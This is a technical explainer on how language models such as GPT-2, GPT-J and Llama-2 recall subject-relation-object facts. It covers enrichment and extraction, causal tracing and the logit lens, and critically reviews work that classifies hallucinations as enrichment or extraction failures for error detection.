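# Detecting factual errors from failures in how a language model recalls facts about a subject

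## How a language model recalls a fact about a subject

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, continues with "Apple". Asked about a more obscure company, a model may name the wrong owner just as fluently, and nothing in the sentence reveals the error. Many methods for catching such errors, commonly called hallucinations, ask the model follow-up questions or have a second model check the claim. Other methods examine the network's internal values while it produces the answer. They draw on interpretability research, which studies what the parts of a trained network compute, and especially on a step-by-step account of how a model retrieves a simple fact. If a step fails in a way that shows up in the internal values, that may be a reason to distrust the answer.

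Nearly all of this research uses facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object. The prompt gives the subject and the relation, and the model has to produce the object. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject is Beats Music, the relation is ownership and the object is Apple. "Attribute" is a broader term for anything the model associates with a subject, so streaming, headphones and Apple could all be attributes of Beats Music. To answer correctly, the model has to pick the attribute that matches the relation.

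### Tokens, layers and attention

A model first splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer name is split into several, as when GPT-2 splits "Pietro Mennea" into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". In the recall account, two positions in the prompt have special roles. The last subject token is the final token of the subject's name, here "Music". The last token is the final token of the whole prompt, here "by", from which the model predicts the next word.

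The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 48 of them in that model. A layer never overwrites a vector. It computes something and adds the result, so every token has a running total that researchers call the residual stream. If $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, then

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

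where $a_i^{\ell}$ comes from the layer's attention part and $m_i^{\ell}$ from its multilayer perceptron, or MLP. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step that does not matter for the argument.) After the last layer the model compares the last token's vector with a vector for every word in the vocabulary. This gives one score per word, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: it raises $e$ to each score and divides by the total.

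The MLP handles each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Only attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, $H$ in all, which work in parallel, and the output of attention for token $i$ is a sum over the tokens that it attends to. Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, call each term of this sum the attention contribution from token $j$ to token $i$:

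$$a_{i,j}^{\ell} = \sum_{h} A_{i,j}^{\ell,h}\; v_j^{\ell,h}, \qquad v_j^{\ell,h} = x_j^{\ell-1}\, W_{VO}^{\ell,h}$$

The sum runs over all $H$ heads. The vector $v_j^{\ell,h}$ is what head $h$ copies from token $j$, and the head's matrix $W_{VO}^{\ell,h}$ determines what goes into it and in what form. The number $A_{i,j}^{\ell,h}$ is the attention weight, the share of its attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$ in head $h$. The row index $i$ always stands for the token that attends, and the column index $j$ for the token it attends to. The weights come from a comparison of the two vectors:

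$$A_{i,j}^{\ell,h} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j}\!\left(\frac{\big(x_i^{\ell-1}W_Q^{\ell,h}\big)\big(x_j^{\ell-1}W_K^{\ell,h}\big)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d/H}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the vectors, and the softmax runs over token $i$ and the tokens before it, so the weights in each row sum to 1.

A token with a larger attention weight can make a smaller attention contribution. Suppose a head at "by" attends to "is", with a scaled score of 2, and "Music", with a score of 0. Softmax gives "is" a weight of 0.88 and "Music" a weight of 0.12. But if the vector that the head copies from "is" has length 0.1 and the one from "Music" has length 5, their contributions have lengths of about 0.09 and 0.6.

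Each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. In "Beats Music is owned by", "owned" comes after "Music", so the information the model adds about Beats Music at "Music" cannot depend on what the prompt asks. A prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" puts part of the relation before the subject, so the vectors at the subject's tokens can include information about it.

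### MLPs at the last subject token

The claim that MLPs deliver facts at the last subject token goes back to experiments by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), who investigated where a model of this kind stores its facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their main tool was activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes as overwriting some of a model's internal values during one run with values saved from a run on a different input, then observing how the output changes. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher reruns the Colosseum prompt but replaces the vector at one layer and one token with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that vector was enough to carry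 the difference between the two prompts.

Meng and colleagues applied a method they call causal tracing to 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, completed correctly. They ran each prompt three ways. In the clean run, the model gave the correct answer an average probability of 27.0 per cent. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. This left the model largely unable to identify the subject, and the probability fell to 8.47 per cent. In the third run, they kept the noise but restored selected internal values from the clean run.

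Restoring the outputs of ten consecutive MLPs at the last subject token, centred on layer 17, raised the probability from 8.47 to 15.0 per cent. This recovered about 35 per cent of the drop from 27.0 per cent that the noise had caused. Restoring attention outputs at the same token raised the probability by only 1.6 percentage points. At the last token of the prompt, attention outputs had the larger effect, and restoring those around layer 32 raised the probability to 16.5 per cent. This late effect was expected, because the model predicts the answer from the last token. The new finding was the earlier effect, in the middle layers at the last subject token.

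To isolate the role of the MLPs, Meng and colleagues restored a clean vector at the last subject token but froze the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring the vector in the lowest layers then no longer helped, so a clean vector in an early layer matters mainly because MLPs in later layers act on it. They proposed that a middle-layer MLP works like a key-value memory. In their account, it takes in a vector that encodes a subject and adds properties of that subject, and attention in high layers then copies the accumulated result to the last token.

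They tested the proposal by rewriting facts with their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one MLP weight matrix so that the vector for a subject retrieves a new object. After they inserted the false fact that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, GPT-2 XL also described him as a physician in response to prompts worded differently from the one used for the edit. Its answer about the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, did not change. Edits generalised best at the last subject token in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18, which matches the tracing results.

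Meng and colleagues show some exceptions to the averages. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was the first word, which is enough to suggest Microsoft. The model's prediction of where Madame de Montesson died seemed to depend mostly on the title "Madame". In one low-confidence case, no part of the subject's name was decisive, and the model's prediction that a person played the piano seemed to come from the word "performing" in the prompt. Answers like these can be correct without any recall specific to the subject.

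*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of how to corrupt the prompt and score the result can change the conclusion. It also gave tentative evidence that some kinds of corruption make a model behave differently from how it normally does, and it recommends replacing tokens rather than adding noise. When Meng and colleagues varied the noise and the tokens they corrupted, they found the same pattern, though the effects were weaker under some settings.

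### Three steps from the subject to the answer

Other researchers soon showed that one can also change a fact by editing weights in places where tracing does not locate it, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stores the fact. This mismatch led Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, to study how information travels through the model while it answers. They used the same GPT-2 and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers), with 1,209 and 1,199 prompts respectively from CounterFact, a collection that Meng and colleagues built. Their account has three steps, and their opening example is "Beats Music is owned by".

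In the first step, enrichment, the vector at the last subject token, "Music", gains attributes of Beats Music over the early and middle layers. The researchers observed this with the logit lens, which nostalgebraist (2020) introduced in the blog post *interpreting GPT*. A model normally compares only its final vector with the vocabulary, and the lens makes the same comparison for a vector from an intermediate layer. For example, suppose that vector is (2, 1) in a toy model, and the words "Apple", "music" and "Sony" have the vectors (1, 1), (0, 2) and (1, −1). Multiplying matching coordinates and adding gives scores of 3, 2 and 1. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so "Apple" ranks first before the model has finished computing.

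Read this way, GPT-2's vector for a subject such as Joe Montana or Iron Man gives a set of related words. At layer 40, the top words for "Iron Man" include "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". Those for "Sukarno", Indonesia's first president, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The vector contains the model's associations with the subject, some of which are false.

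To measure enrichment, Geva and colleagues collected Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject and kept the less common words, about 1,150 tokens per subject for GPT-2. The attributes rate is the share of the lens's top 50 words that appear in this set. At the last subject token, it rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent, well above the rate at the first subject token, the token after the subject or the last token. Fifty random words from GPT-2's vocabulary would score about 2 per cent. The measure counts any word that appears near the subject in Wikipedia, even if it doesn't answer a question about the subject. The high rate therefore shows that the vector contains a lot of related material, but not how much of it is correct.

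Most of the information about a subject's attributes seems to come from early MLP updates. Averaged over a subject's tokens, the initial vectors had an attributes rate of only 4.1 per cent in GPT-2 and 11.5 per cent in GPT-J. The researchers deleted the updates that ten consecutive layers made to the last subject token. Deleting early MLP updates reduced GPT-2's attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88 per cent, while deleting attention updates reduced it by less than 30 per cent. For Beats Music, they found one component of the MLP at layer 20 that pushes the subject's vector towards words such as "Technology", "Apple", "iPod", "iOS" and "cloud". They picked such components by hand and did not count how often a model contains one for a given subject.

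The lens works reasonably well for GPT-2 but favours some vocabulary items over others until the very end of the network, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). Geva and colleagues acknowledge that it only approximates what a vector encodes, especially in early layers. They argue that this is unlikely to explain a steady rise that starts low and continues into the last layers, where the lens is most reliable.

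In the second step, information about the relation reaches the last token. The researchers studied this step with their own method, attention knockout, which blocks attention between chosen tokens. Before the softmax, they set the score for the blocked pair to minus infinity, so its weight becomes zero and the remaining weights increase proportionally to sum to one. Suppose "by" gives weights of 0.1 to "Beats", 0.4 to "Music", 0.1 to "is", 0.1 to "owned" and 0.3 to itself. Blocking the two subject tokens changes the other weights to 0.2 for "is", 0.2 for "owned" and 0.6 for "by". If the probability of "Apple" then falls from 0.50 to 0.20, the knockout has reduced it by 60 per cent.

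When Geva and colleagues blocked the last token's attention to the real subjects, over nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, the largest drop was also 60 per cent, and it came in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the non-subject tokens, which express the relation, caused a drop of 35 to 45 per cent in earlier layers. So the last token receives information about the relation before information about the subject. A separate analysis of the Beats Music prompt used gradients to estimate how much each token influences the answer at each layer, and it found the same order. The word "owned" mattered in the first few layers, after which its information seemed to have moved into the last token, while the subject's tokens stayed relevant until deep in the network.

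The last subject token again mattered most. Blocking it usually reduced the prediction's probability by 50 to 100 per cent, while the prediction usually survived when the researchers blocked all the other subject tokens. Both models also rely on the first token in the prompt, which is often part of the subject. When the first position was left unblocked, blocking the subject reduced the probability by up to 40 per cent instead of 60. Knockout can also underestimate a token's importance, because information may have passed from that token to others in layers before the block.

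Extraction is the third step. By now the vector at "by" carries the relation and the vector at "Music" carries many attributes. Attention heads in the upper layers use the first as a query against the second and copy out the attribute that fits. To test whether what moves is the answer itself, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the attention update at the last token in each layer. If the top word of the update was the word that the model finally predicted, they counted an extraction event. Attention produced at least one such event for 68.2 per cent of the prompts in GPT-2 and 76.7 per cent in GPT-J. MLP updates did so for 31.3 and 41 per cent. Knockout shows what the attention events depend on:

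| Attention from the last token | GPT-2: prompts with an extraction event (%) | GPT-J: prompts with an extraction event (%) |
|---|---|---|
| To all tokens | 68.2 | 76.7 |
| Subject tokens blocked | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Non-subject tokens blocked | 31.5 | 45.6 |
| Only the last subject token and the last token open | 44.4 | 34.8 |

In GPT-2, the extraction rate is higher when only those two positions are open than when all the subject tokens or all the non-subject tokens are blocked, which supports the view that the essential information has gathered there. In GPT-J, however, the rate with only those two positions open is 34.8 per cent, lower than with all the non-subject tokens blocked, so other positions evidently contribute.

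Extraction picks out an answer that is not yet prominent in the subject's vector. Just before attention read that vector, the eventual answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, but it ranked first in the attention update. Extraction also depends on the subject's vector having been enriched first. Giving attention an early-layer version of that vector cut the extraction rate by up to 50 per cent, while using early versions of the other tokens' vectors reduced it less.

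Attention heads seem to store some facts in their parameters. In 30.2 per cent of extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, the parameters of some head map a token of the subject directly to the answer. For example, one head in GPT-2's layer 37 links "iPod" to "Apple". These mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Meng and colleagues placed factual knowledge in the middle-layer MLPs, but in Geva and colleagues' later account, the early MLPs and the upper attention heads also store much of it.

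### Newer models and other routes

Both studies used models that are now old and small. Later work broadly supports their account but adds complications. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated causal tracing on four models, including Qwen, and found the same two sites, early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token and late attention where the answer appears. In Qwen, it also found a contribution from early attention. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) concluded that Qwen-type models hold factual associations more in attention than in MLPs, while GPT-type models follow the original pattern. The two papers agree that early attention contributes in Qwen but disagree about whether it contributes more than the MLPs.

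In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) examined enrichment more closely in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. In their example, the model completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". They first froze the subject's vectors at the output of one layer and fed them to every layer above. The earliest layer at which this still produced "German" was layer 9, so nothing that later layers do to the subject's tokens is necessary. To test which of the layers up to that point the model needs, they sent the subject's initial vectors straight into a higher layer and gave the skipped layers values from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. The model still answered "German" after a jump to layer 4 and a second jump from there to layer 8, but it answered "English" when the first jump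 went to layer 5.

For most of the facts Hochman and colleagues tested, the model needed more than one layer, and the necessary layers were often not adjacent. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers that sufficed, usually deeper and larger than the set the model uses in an ordinary run. This makes it harder to check whether a model has loaded a fact, because there is no single layer to inspect, and the model may still recall the fact through one set of layers when another is damaged. It may also explain the editing puzzle, since Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works when it changes a transformation the computation needs, which may not be where the fact is stored.

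Hochman and colleagues note that when the relation follows the subject, as in "Beats Music is owned by", enrichment and extraction can also occur at the relation's tokens and the last token, where deeper layers combine subject and relation. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the three-step picture as canonical and adds that the contributions of several mechanisms sum to give the final score. Under that view, "Apple" may get the highest score because several modest contributions add up, and no single head has to supply the fact on its own.

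### Correct answers only

Almost all of this evidence comes from prompts that the models answered correctly. Meng and colleagues used 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly, Geva and colleagues kept only correct predictions, and Hochman and colleagues trace routes to the correct answer. Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that research of this kind hardly examines how errors arise.

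This account suggests that recall could fail in two places. The correct object may never reach the subject's tokens, or it may reach them but lose out at extraction. Weak attention to the subject may accompany either failure. But the absence of a step seen in correct answers is a useful warning sign only if wrong answers tend to lack that step, which correct answers alone cannot show. In GPT-2, 31.8 per cent of the correct answers had no extraction event from attention, so a detector that flagged every answer without one would have wrongly flagged nearly a third of the correct answers.

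Most detectors combine many internal values into one score. They usually do this with a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal values to predict a property such as whether the answer is correct. A linear probe multiplies each value by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. With internal values of 0.3 and 0.1, learned weights of 8 and 4 and a constant of −2, the sum is 0.8 and the probe's estimate is 0.69. Meng and colleagues repeat a standard warning that a probe's results may not reflect the network's behaviour, because the probe can find information in a vector that the model never uses. This matters little for predicting errors, but it means that a successful probe does not by itself show why the model went wrong.

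Researchers commonly measure how well such a score separates right answers from wrong ones by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose a detector scores three correct answers at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two wrong ones at 0.6 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that scored answers at random would reach 0.5 on average, and a perfect one would reach 1.0.

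AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on how common errors are. That makes it convenient for comparing detectors across datasets, but a user also needs the error rate to know how likely a flagged answer is to be wrong. Suppose a detector either flags or passes each answer, and it flags 80 per cent of the wrong answers and 20 per cent of the correct ones. Its AUROC is 0.8. If half of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 500, of which 400 are errors. If only 50 are wrong, it flags 230, of which 40 are errors, so more than four out of five warnings are false.

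## Enrichment failure and extraction failure

In an enrichment failure, the early layers never add the correct object to the representations of the subject's tokens. In an extraction failure, they add it, but the later layers select another attribute. For example, a model that has never linked Beats Music with Apple might complete "Beats Music is owned by" with any well-known company. A model that has made the link might still answer "Dre", the rapper who co-founded the Beats brand, if that association is stronger.

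Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, looked for these failures in the wrong answers of three models: a version of Llama-2 7B that Meta fine-tuned to follow instructions, EleutherAI's Pythia 6.9B, and GPT-J. They took prompts such as "The mother tongue of Victor Horta is" from ParaRel, a collection of simple facts in several wordings. They kept only relations for which a subject has one correct object, such as native language, manufacturer and continent, which left about 80,000 prompts.

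They marked an answer correct if the true object begins with the model's most probable capitalised token. They dropped a prompt if none of the model's 50 most probable tokens was capitalised. That left between 32,477 (GPT-J) and 50,682 (Llama-2) prompts per model, and every model answered at least half of them incorrectly.

### Sorting errors by the rank of the true object

Yu and colleagues sorted the wrong answers with the logit lens. At the last subject token $s$, they took the output $m_s^{\ell}$ of the MLP in each layer $\ell$, compared it with every token in the vocabulary, and noted where the true object $o$ came in the ranking. Rank 1 is the top. Only the best rank over all the layers counts:

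$$\rho^{*}(o) = \min_{\ell}\; \operatorname{rank}\big(o \mid m_s^{\ell}\big)$$

If $\rho^{*}(o)$ lies within the top 1 per cent of the vocabulary, they consider the object sufficiently recalled and call the error an extraction failure. Otherwise they call it an enrichment failure. The cutoff is rank 320 for Llama-2, whose vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, and rank 502 for the other two models.

Two invented cases show how the test works. Suppose a four-layer model with a 32,000-token vocabulary completes "Halden Shipping has its headquarters in" with "London", but the true answer is Oslo. In the four MLP outputs at "Shipping", "Oslo" ranks 9,400th, 4,100th, 2,750th and 6,000th. The best rank, 2,750, is outside the top 320, so this is an enrichment failure. The same model completes "Marta Lind was born in" with "Paris", where she made her career, but she was born in Bergen. At "Lind", "Bergen"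 ranks 5,200th, 900th, 45th and 310th. The best rank, 45, is inside the top 320, so this is an extraction failure.

The shares of the two failures differ a great deal between the models:

| | Llama-2 7B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 25,204 | 10,277 | 8,646 |
| Wrong answers | 25,478 | 31,110 | 23,831 |
| Accuracy (%) | 49.7 | 24.8 | 26.6 |
| Enrichment failures (% of wrong answers) | 22.1 | 30.2 | 67.3 |
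| Extraction failures (% of wrong answers) | 77.9 | 69.8 | 32.7 |

Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has so many enrichment failures because it has less general world knowledge than more recent models, but their accuracy figures make that doubtful. Pythia answered slightly fewer of its prompts correctly than GPT-J did, yet its share of enrichment failures is less than half as large. The lens may instead read GPT-J's MLP outputs less well, or the two models may load facts through different parts of the network.

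In the researchers' examples of enrichment failure in Llama-2, the model gives Japan as the country of origin of mantecadas, a Spanish cake, and completes "Korrespodent is formed in" with "April", where the expected answer is Ukraine. In an example of extraction failure, it gives Chicago instead of Dallas as the origin of the singer Darrell Nulisch. The researchers observe that in many extraction failures the model ignores the relation and names something strongly associated with the subject, sometimes the subject itself.

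Some of these errors are not failures of recall. "Formed in" can introduce a month as well as a country, so "April" may only show that the prompt was ambiguous. In another example, which the paper's opening figure also uses to illustrate extraction failure, the model gives Russia as Vladimir Nabokov's birthplace, and the dataset marks this as wrong because its answer is Germany. Nabokov was born in St Petersburg but later lived in Berlin for years, so "Germany" is a real attribute of his and could easily rank high at his name. The test then counts a correct answer as an extraction failure, because every supposed error that passes the 1 per cent limit goes into that group, whatever its cause.

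### Evidence from inside the network

Yu and colleagues next compared the two groups of errors with the correct answers, layer by layer. For the MLPs, they measured the true object's lens score at the last subject token. For attention, they measured how far the update at the last token favours the true object over other candidates:

$$I_a^{\ell}(o) = a_T^{\ell} \cdot \big(e_o - \bar{e}_{o'}\big)$$

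Here $a_T^{\ell}$ is the attention output at the last token $T$, $e_o$ is the vocabulary vector of the true object, and $\bar{e}_{o'}$ is the average vocabulary vector of the 100 tokens that the MLPs promote most strongly at the subject. A high value means attention promotes the true object more than the subject's other attributes.

In the early and middle layers, the MLPs added a good deal of information about the true object for correct answers and extraction failures, but much less for enrichment failures. In both kinds of error, attention separated the true object from the other candidates less well than in correct answers. The researchers conclude that extraction depends on enrichment, as Geva and colleagues had concluded from correct answers.

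The MLP result partly follows from how the researchers formed the groups, since they used the same MLP outputs to do so. The attention result would be expected for any wrong answer, because a model that had singled out the true object would usually have produced it. Activation patching, which does not rely on the lens, provides better evidence.

The patching experiment compares the ordinary run, in which the model gives its wrong answer $o'$, with a run in which random noise on the subject's initial vectors makes that answer less dominant. The researchers measure the error by a log ratio:

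$$y = \log \frac{p(o' \mid u)}{p(o \mid u)}$$

where $u$ is the prompt. A positive $y$ means that the model prefers the wrong answer. For example, suppose $y$ is 3.0 in the ordinary run and 0.5 in the noised run. If putting one MLP's ordinary output back into the noised run raises $y$ to 1.3, that output accounts for 0.8 of the preference for the wrong answer.

The published account is inconsistent about the direction of the patching. Its numbered steps put values from the ordinary run into the noised run, as in the example, but the explanation after them describes replacing the ordinary run's values with noised ones. The published formula subtracts $y$ for the ordinary run, whereas the example subtracts $y$ for the noised run. An earlier version of the paper, *Mechanisms of Non-Factual Hallucination in Language Models* (2024), has a consistent formula that matches the example. The published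 heat maps, whose scales start at zero, also fit that formula.

The outputs with the largest effects mostly came from lower-layer MLPs at the subject for enrichment failures, and from upper-layer attention at the last token for extraction failures. This matches the recall account, and the researchers had not used patching to form the groups.

However, the noise did not make these runs truthful. On average it lowered $y$ from 11.7 to 2.3, according to the paper's appendix. If the logarithm is natural, the wrong answer was still about ten times as probable as the true one, down from about 120,000 times. So the experiment mostly locates the components that make a wrong answer much more probable than the true one, which may not be the components that keep the true answer from being more probable.

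In the earlier version, Yu and colleagues reversed the procedure, sorting the errors by patching and using the lens as the check. They called an error "early-site" if the outputs in the lower half of the network, at the first subject token, had larger effects on average than those in the upper half, at the last token. Otherwise they called it "late-site". Of 6,097 wrong answers from Llama-2, 31.9 per cent were early-site and 68.1 per cent late-site, not far from the 22.1 and 77.9 per cent from the rank test on the larger set of prompts. Using the lens, they found that lower-layer MLPs contributed about as much towards the true object in late-site errors as in correct answers, but much less in early-site errors.

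Each version forms the groups with one method and checks them with the other, so the agreement is some evidence that the distinction is not an artefact of the lens. But it doesn't show that the two methods would group individual errors the same way. The earlier version also found large effects from upper-layer MLPs at the last token, which the published comparison leaves out.

The earlier version also traced the failures back through training, using 32 checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B and sorting the finished model's errors into early-site and late-site errors. Over roughly the first half of training, the lower-layer MLPs learned to promote the true object for late-site errors and for facts that the finished model gets right, but to suppress it for early-site errors. Upper-layer attention began to promote true objects only after the MLPs had matured, and only for facts that the finished model gets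 right. This suggests that in many extraction failures, the lower-layer MLPs learned to promote the true object but upper-layer attention never did.

### Signs on the outside

If the two failures are different, they should also differ in features we can measure without looking at the layers. Yu and colleagues compared three such features, averaging each one over the three models.

Association strength is the product of the initial vectors of the subject and an object, before any layer has processed them. For enrichment failures it was 0.47 with the true object and 0.81 with the wrong one, and for extraction failures it was 1.17 and 1.69. The subject is more strongly associated with the wrong object in both groups, but both associations are much stronger in extraction failures. This fits the idea that enrichment failures mostly concern obscure subjects, about which the model has few associations,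 and that in extraction failures a strong association with the wrong object keeps the model from giving the right answer.

Robustness is the share of trials in which the wrong answer stays ahead of the true one after random noise is added to the subject. It was 0.86 for enrichment failures and 0.45 for extraction failures. The researchers think noise corrects extraction failures more often because the model has already retrieved the correct object and is only one step away from choosing it. But noise also weakens strong associations between the subject and a wrong answer, which could produce the same pattern.

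The third feature is the entropy of the model's prediction, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more tokens. The published paper states that the model is less certain in enrichment failures, but it reports a lower entropy for them (4.54) than for extraction failures (4.76). In the earlier version, which covers only Llama-2 for this analysis and sorts errors by patching, early-site errors had the higher entropy (4.39 against 4.17), which matched the text. The statement may be left over from that version after the numbers changed. The difference is small in both versions, and its direction is unsettled.

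Low entropy does not reliably indicate a true answer. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares real people with invented ones in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. The two prompts in each pair have the same wording, and their names have the same token length. The method subtracts the model's vectors for the two prompts at the last token and reads the difference with the lens. This shows what the real name adds, such as alternating current for Tesla and radioactivity for Curie. An invented name such as Halvard Kessler adds only fragments of the name, as one would expect if enrichment had found nothing. Yet the model can answer confidently about the invented person, and entropy alone does not separate these answers from confident recall.

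### How a wrong attribute wins

The patching results place extraction failures in upper-layer attention but do not explain why attention would pass on a wrong attribute when the right one is present. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023), a study of correct answers, suggests a plausible explanation. The study mainly used Pythia 2.8B and 106 hand-written prompts, such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", and kept only those for which the correct object was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens. It found that several kinds of component each raise the scores of many words, and that the correct object scores highest because their contributions add up on it.

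The researchers use direct logit attribution. The last token's final vector is the sum of the components' outputs, so they can multiply each output by a word's vector to get that component's contribution to the word's logit, treating the rescaling step as a fixed factor. They can also split an attention head's contribution into a part from the subject's tokens and a part from the relation's tokens.

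Subject heads draw at least ten times as much of their support for the correct object from the subject's tokens as from the relation's. Each specialises in some kind of attribute and extracts it regardless of the relation in the prompt. For example, one head adds "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt is about which country he is from. Chughtai and colleagues call this misfiring. Relation heads draw mostly on the relation's tokens. They attend to words such as "country" and raise the scores of many countries, without favouring the right one. Mixed heads draw on both subject and relation, and MLPs at the last token raise the scores of whole categories, much like relation heads. Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18 per cent of the correct object's logit, relation heads 24 per cent, mixed heads 27 per cent and MLPs 30 per cent, excluding a few components that lowered it.

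One mixed head in layer 22 shows how contributions from the relation and the subject combine. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the head's attention to the relation's tokens adds 1.08 to the score of "games" and 1.03 to that of "basketball". Its attention to the subject's tokens adds another 0.40 to "basketball" but less to "games", so "basketball" leads in total by 1.43 to 1.35.

The same arithmetic can produce an error. In the earlier version of their paper, Yu and colleagues use the prompt "Toulouse is the twin city of", which a model completes with "Paris" although Atlanta is one of the correct answers. The figures below are invented, but they show how that could happen:

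| Contribution to the score | Atlanta | Paris | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Relation heads | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Mixed heads | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| MLPs | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Total | 3.7 | 5.8 | 3.2 |

If these were the only three candidates, softmax would give Paris a probability of 84 per cent, Atlanta 10 per cent and France 6 per cent. The relation heads and MLPs promote cities over France but don't distinguish between cities, so the choice between Paris and Atlanta depends on the subject heads and the mixed heads. The mixed heads slightly favour Atlanta, but the subject heads strongly favour Paris because they respond to how closely a word is associated with Toulouse. Atlanta would have had the highest probability if the mixed heads had added 3.5 to its score instead of 1.2.

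Chughtai and colleagues' data contain signs of such competition even in correct answers. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the model ranks France first, Belgium second and Paris third. Paris is a strong attribute of the tower but is not a country. When they applied one of the heads that extract countries to the vector for Niels Bohr, who was Danish, the head's top words included "Swedish" and "Sweden" as well as "Danish".

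Seen this way, the two failures are versions of the same problem. The model gives the wrong answer $o'$ when the total of all contributions $c$ favours it:

$$\sum_{c} c \cdot \big(e_{o'} - e_o\big) > 0$$

In an enrichment failure, the components that read the subject add almost no support for the true object. In an extraction failure, they add some, but the wrong object gets more. There is no natural threshold between the two, because this support varies continuously.

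Chughtai and colleagues studied prompts that the model could answer, so applying this explanation to errors is an inference. They also describe their boundaries between types of head as somewhat arbitrary. Larger models may work differently. In Pythia 6.9B, which Yu and colleagues also used, relation heads often do favour the correct attribute. One head in layer 26 extracts basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham, although it attends only to the relation's tokens. When the researchers blocked attention from the relation's tokens to the subject, the head no longer favoured the right sport, which suggests that information about the subject had already moved to the relation's tokens. In such a model, the correct object can also be lost in this transfer, and the rank test would count that as an extraction failure.

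### What the 1 per cent limit measures

The limit is a choice, and it affects how an error is classified. In the invented error about Marta Lind, her birthplace only reached rank 45, so a limit of 0.1 per cent, or rank 32, would make the error an enrichment failure. Results from correct answers don't settle which limit to use. Yu and colleagues found that the object reached the top 1 per cent for the vast majority of correct answers. But when Geva and colleagues read GPT-2's running vector instead of the separate MLP outputs, the object's average rank just before extraction was about 1,000, outside the 1 per cent limit of 502.

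Taking the best rank over all layers also makes the test easier to pass than the figure of 1 per cent suggests. Suppose a word's rank were random in each of Llama-2's 32 layers and independent from layer to layer. The chance that it would reach the top 1 per cent at least once is

$$1 - 0.99^{32} \approx 0.275$$

so more than a quarter of unrelated words would pass. Real layers are not independent, which probably lowers the figure, but the calculation shows how much a control matters.

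Common objects make this worse, and many of the true objects in ParaRel are countries, languages and continents. If an MLP tends to promote "English" or "France" for almost any name, these words will rank high even for subjects the model knows nothing about, and the test will count errors on those subjects as extraction failures. One could check this by also ranking other possible answers, such as the names of other countries. If the true country ranked no higher than the others, its high rank would not show that the model had recalled anything about the subject. Yu and colleagues report no such comparison.

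The lens is least reliable in the early layers, where much of the enrichment happens. An object could be present there in a form the lens cannot read, which would make an extraction failure look like an enrichment failure. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) notes that a tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer, would reduce this problem.

Reading only MLP outputs can also mislead. Research on Qwen models suggests that early attention contributes to recall, and the test would miss a fact that arrived that way. And even if a fact ranks high in one MLP's output, that MLP may not have retrieved it. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), a study of questions with several correct answers, notes that it is hard to tell whether a component recalls a fact from its parameters or amplifies one already in the residual stream.

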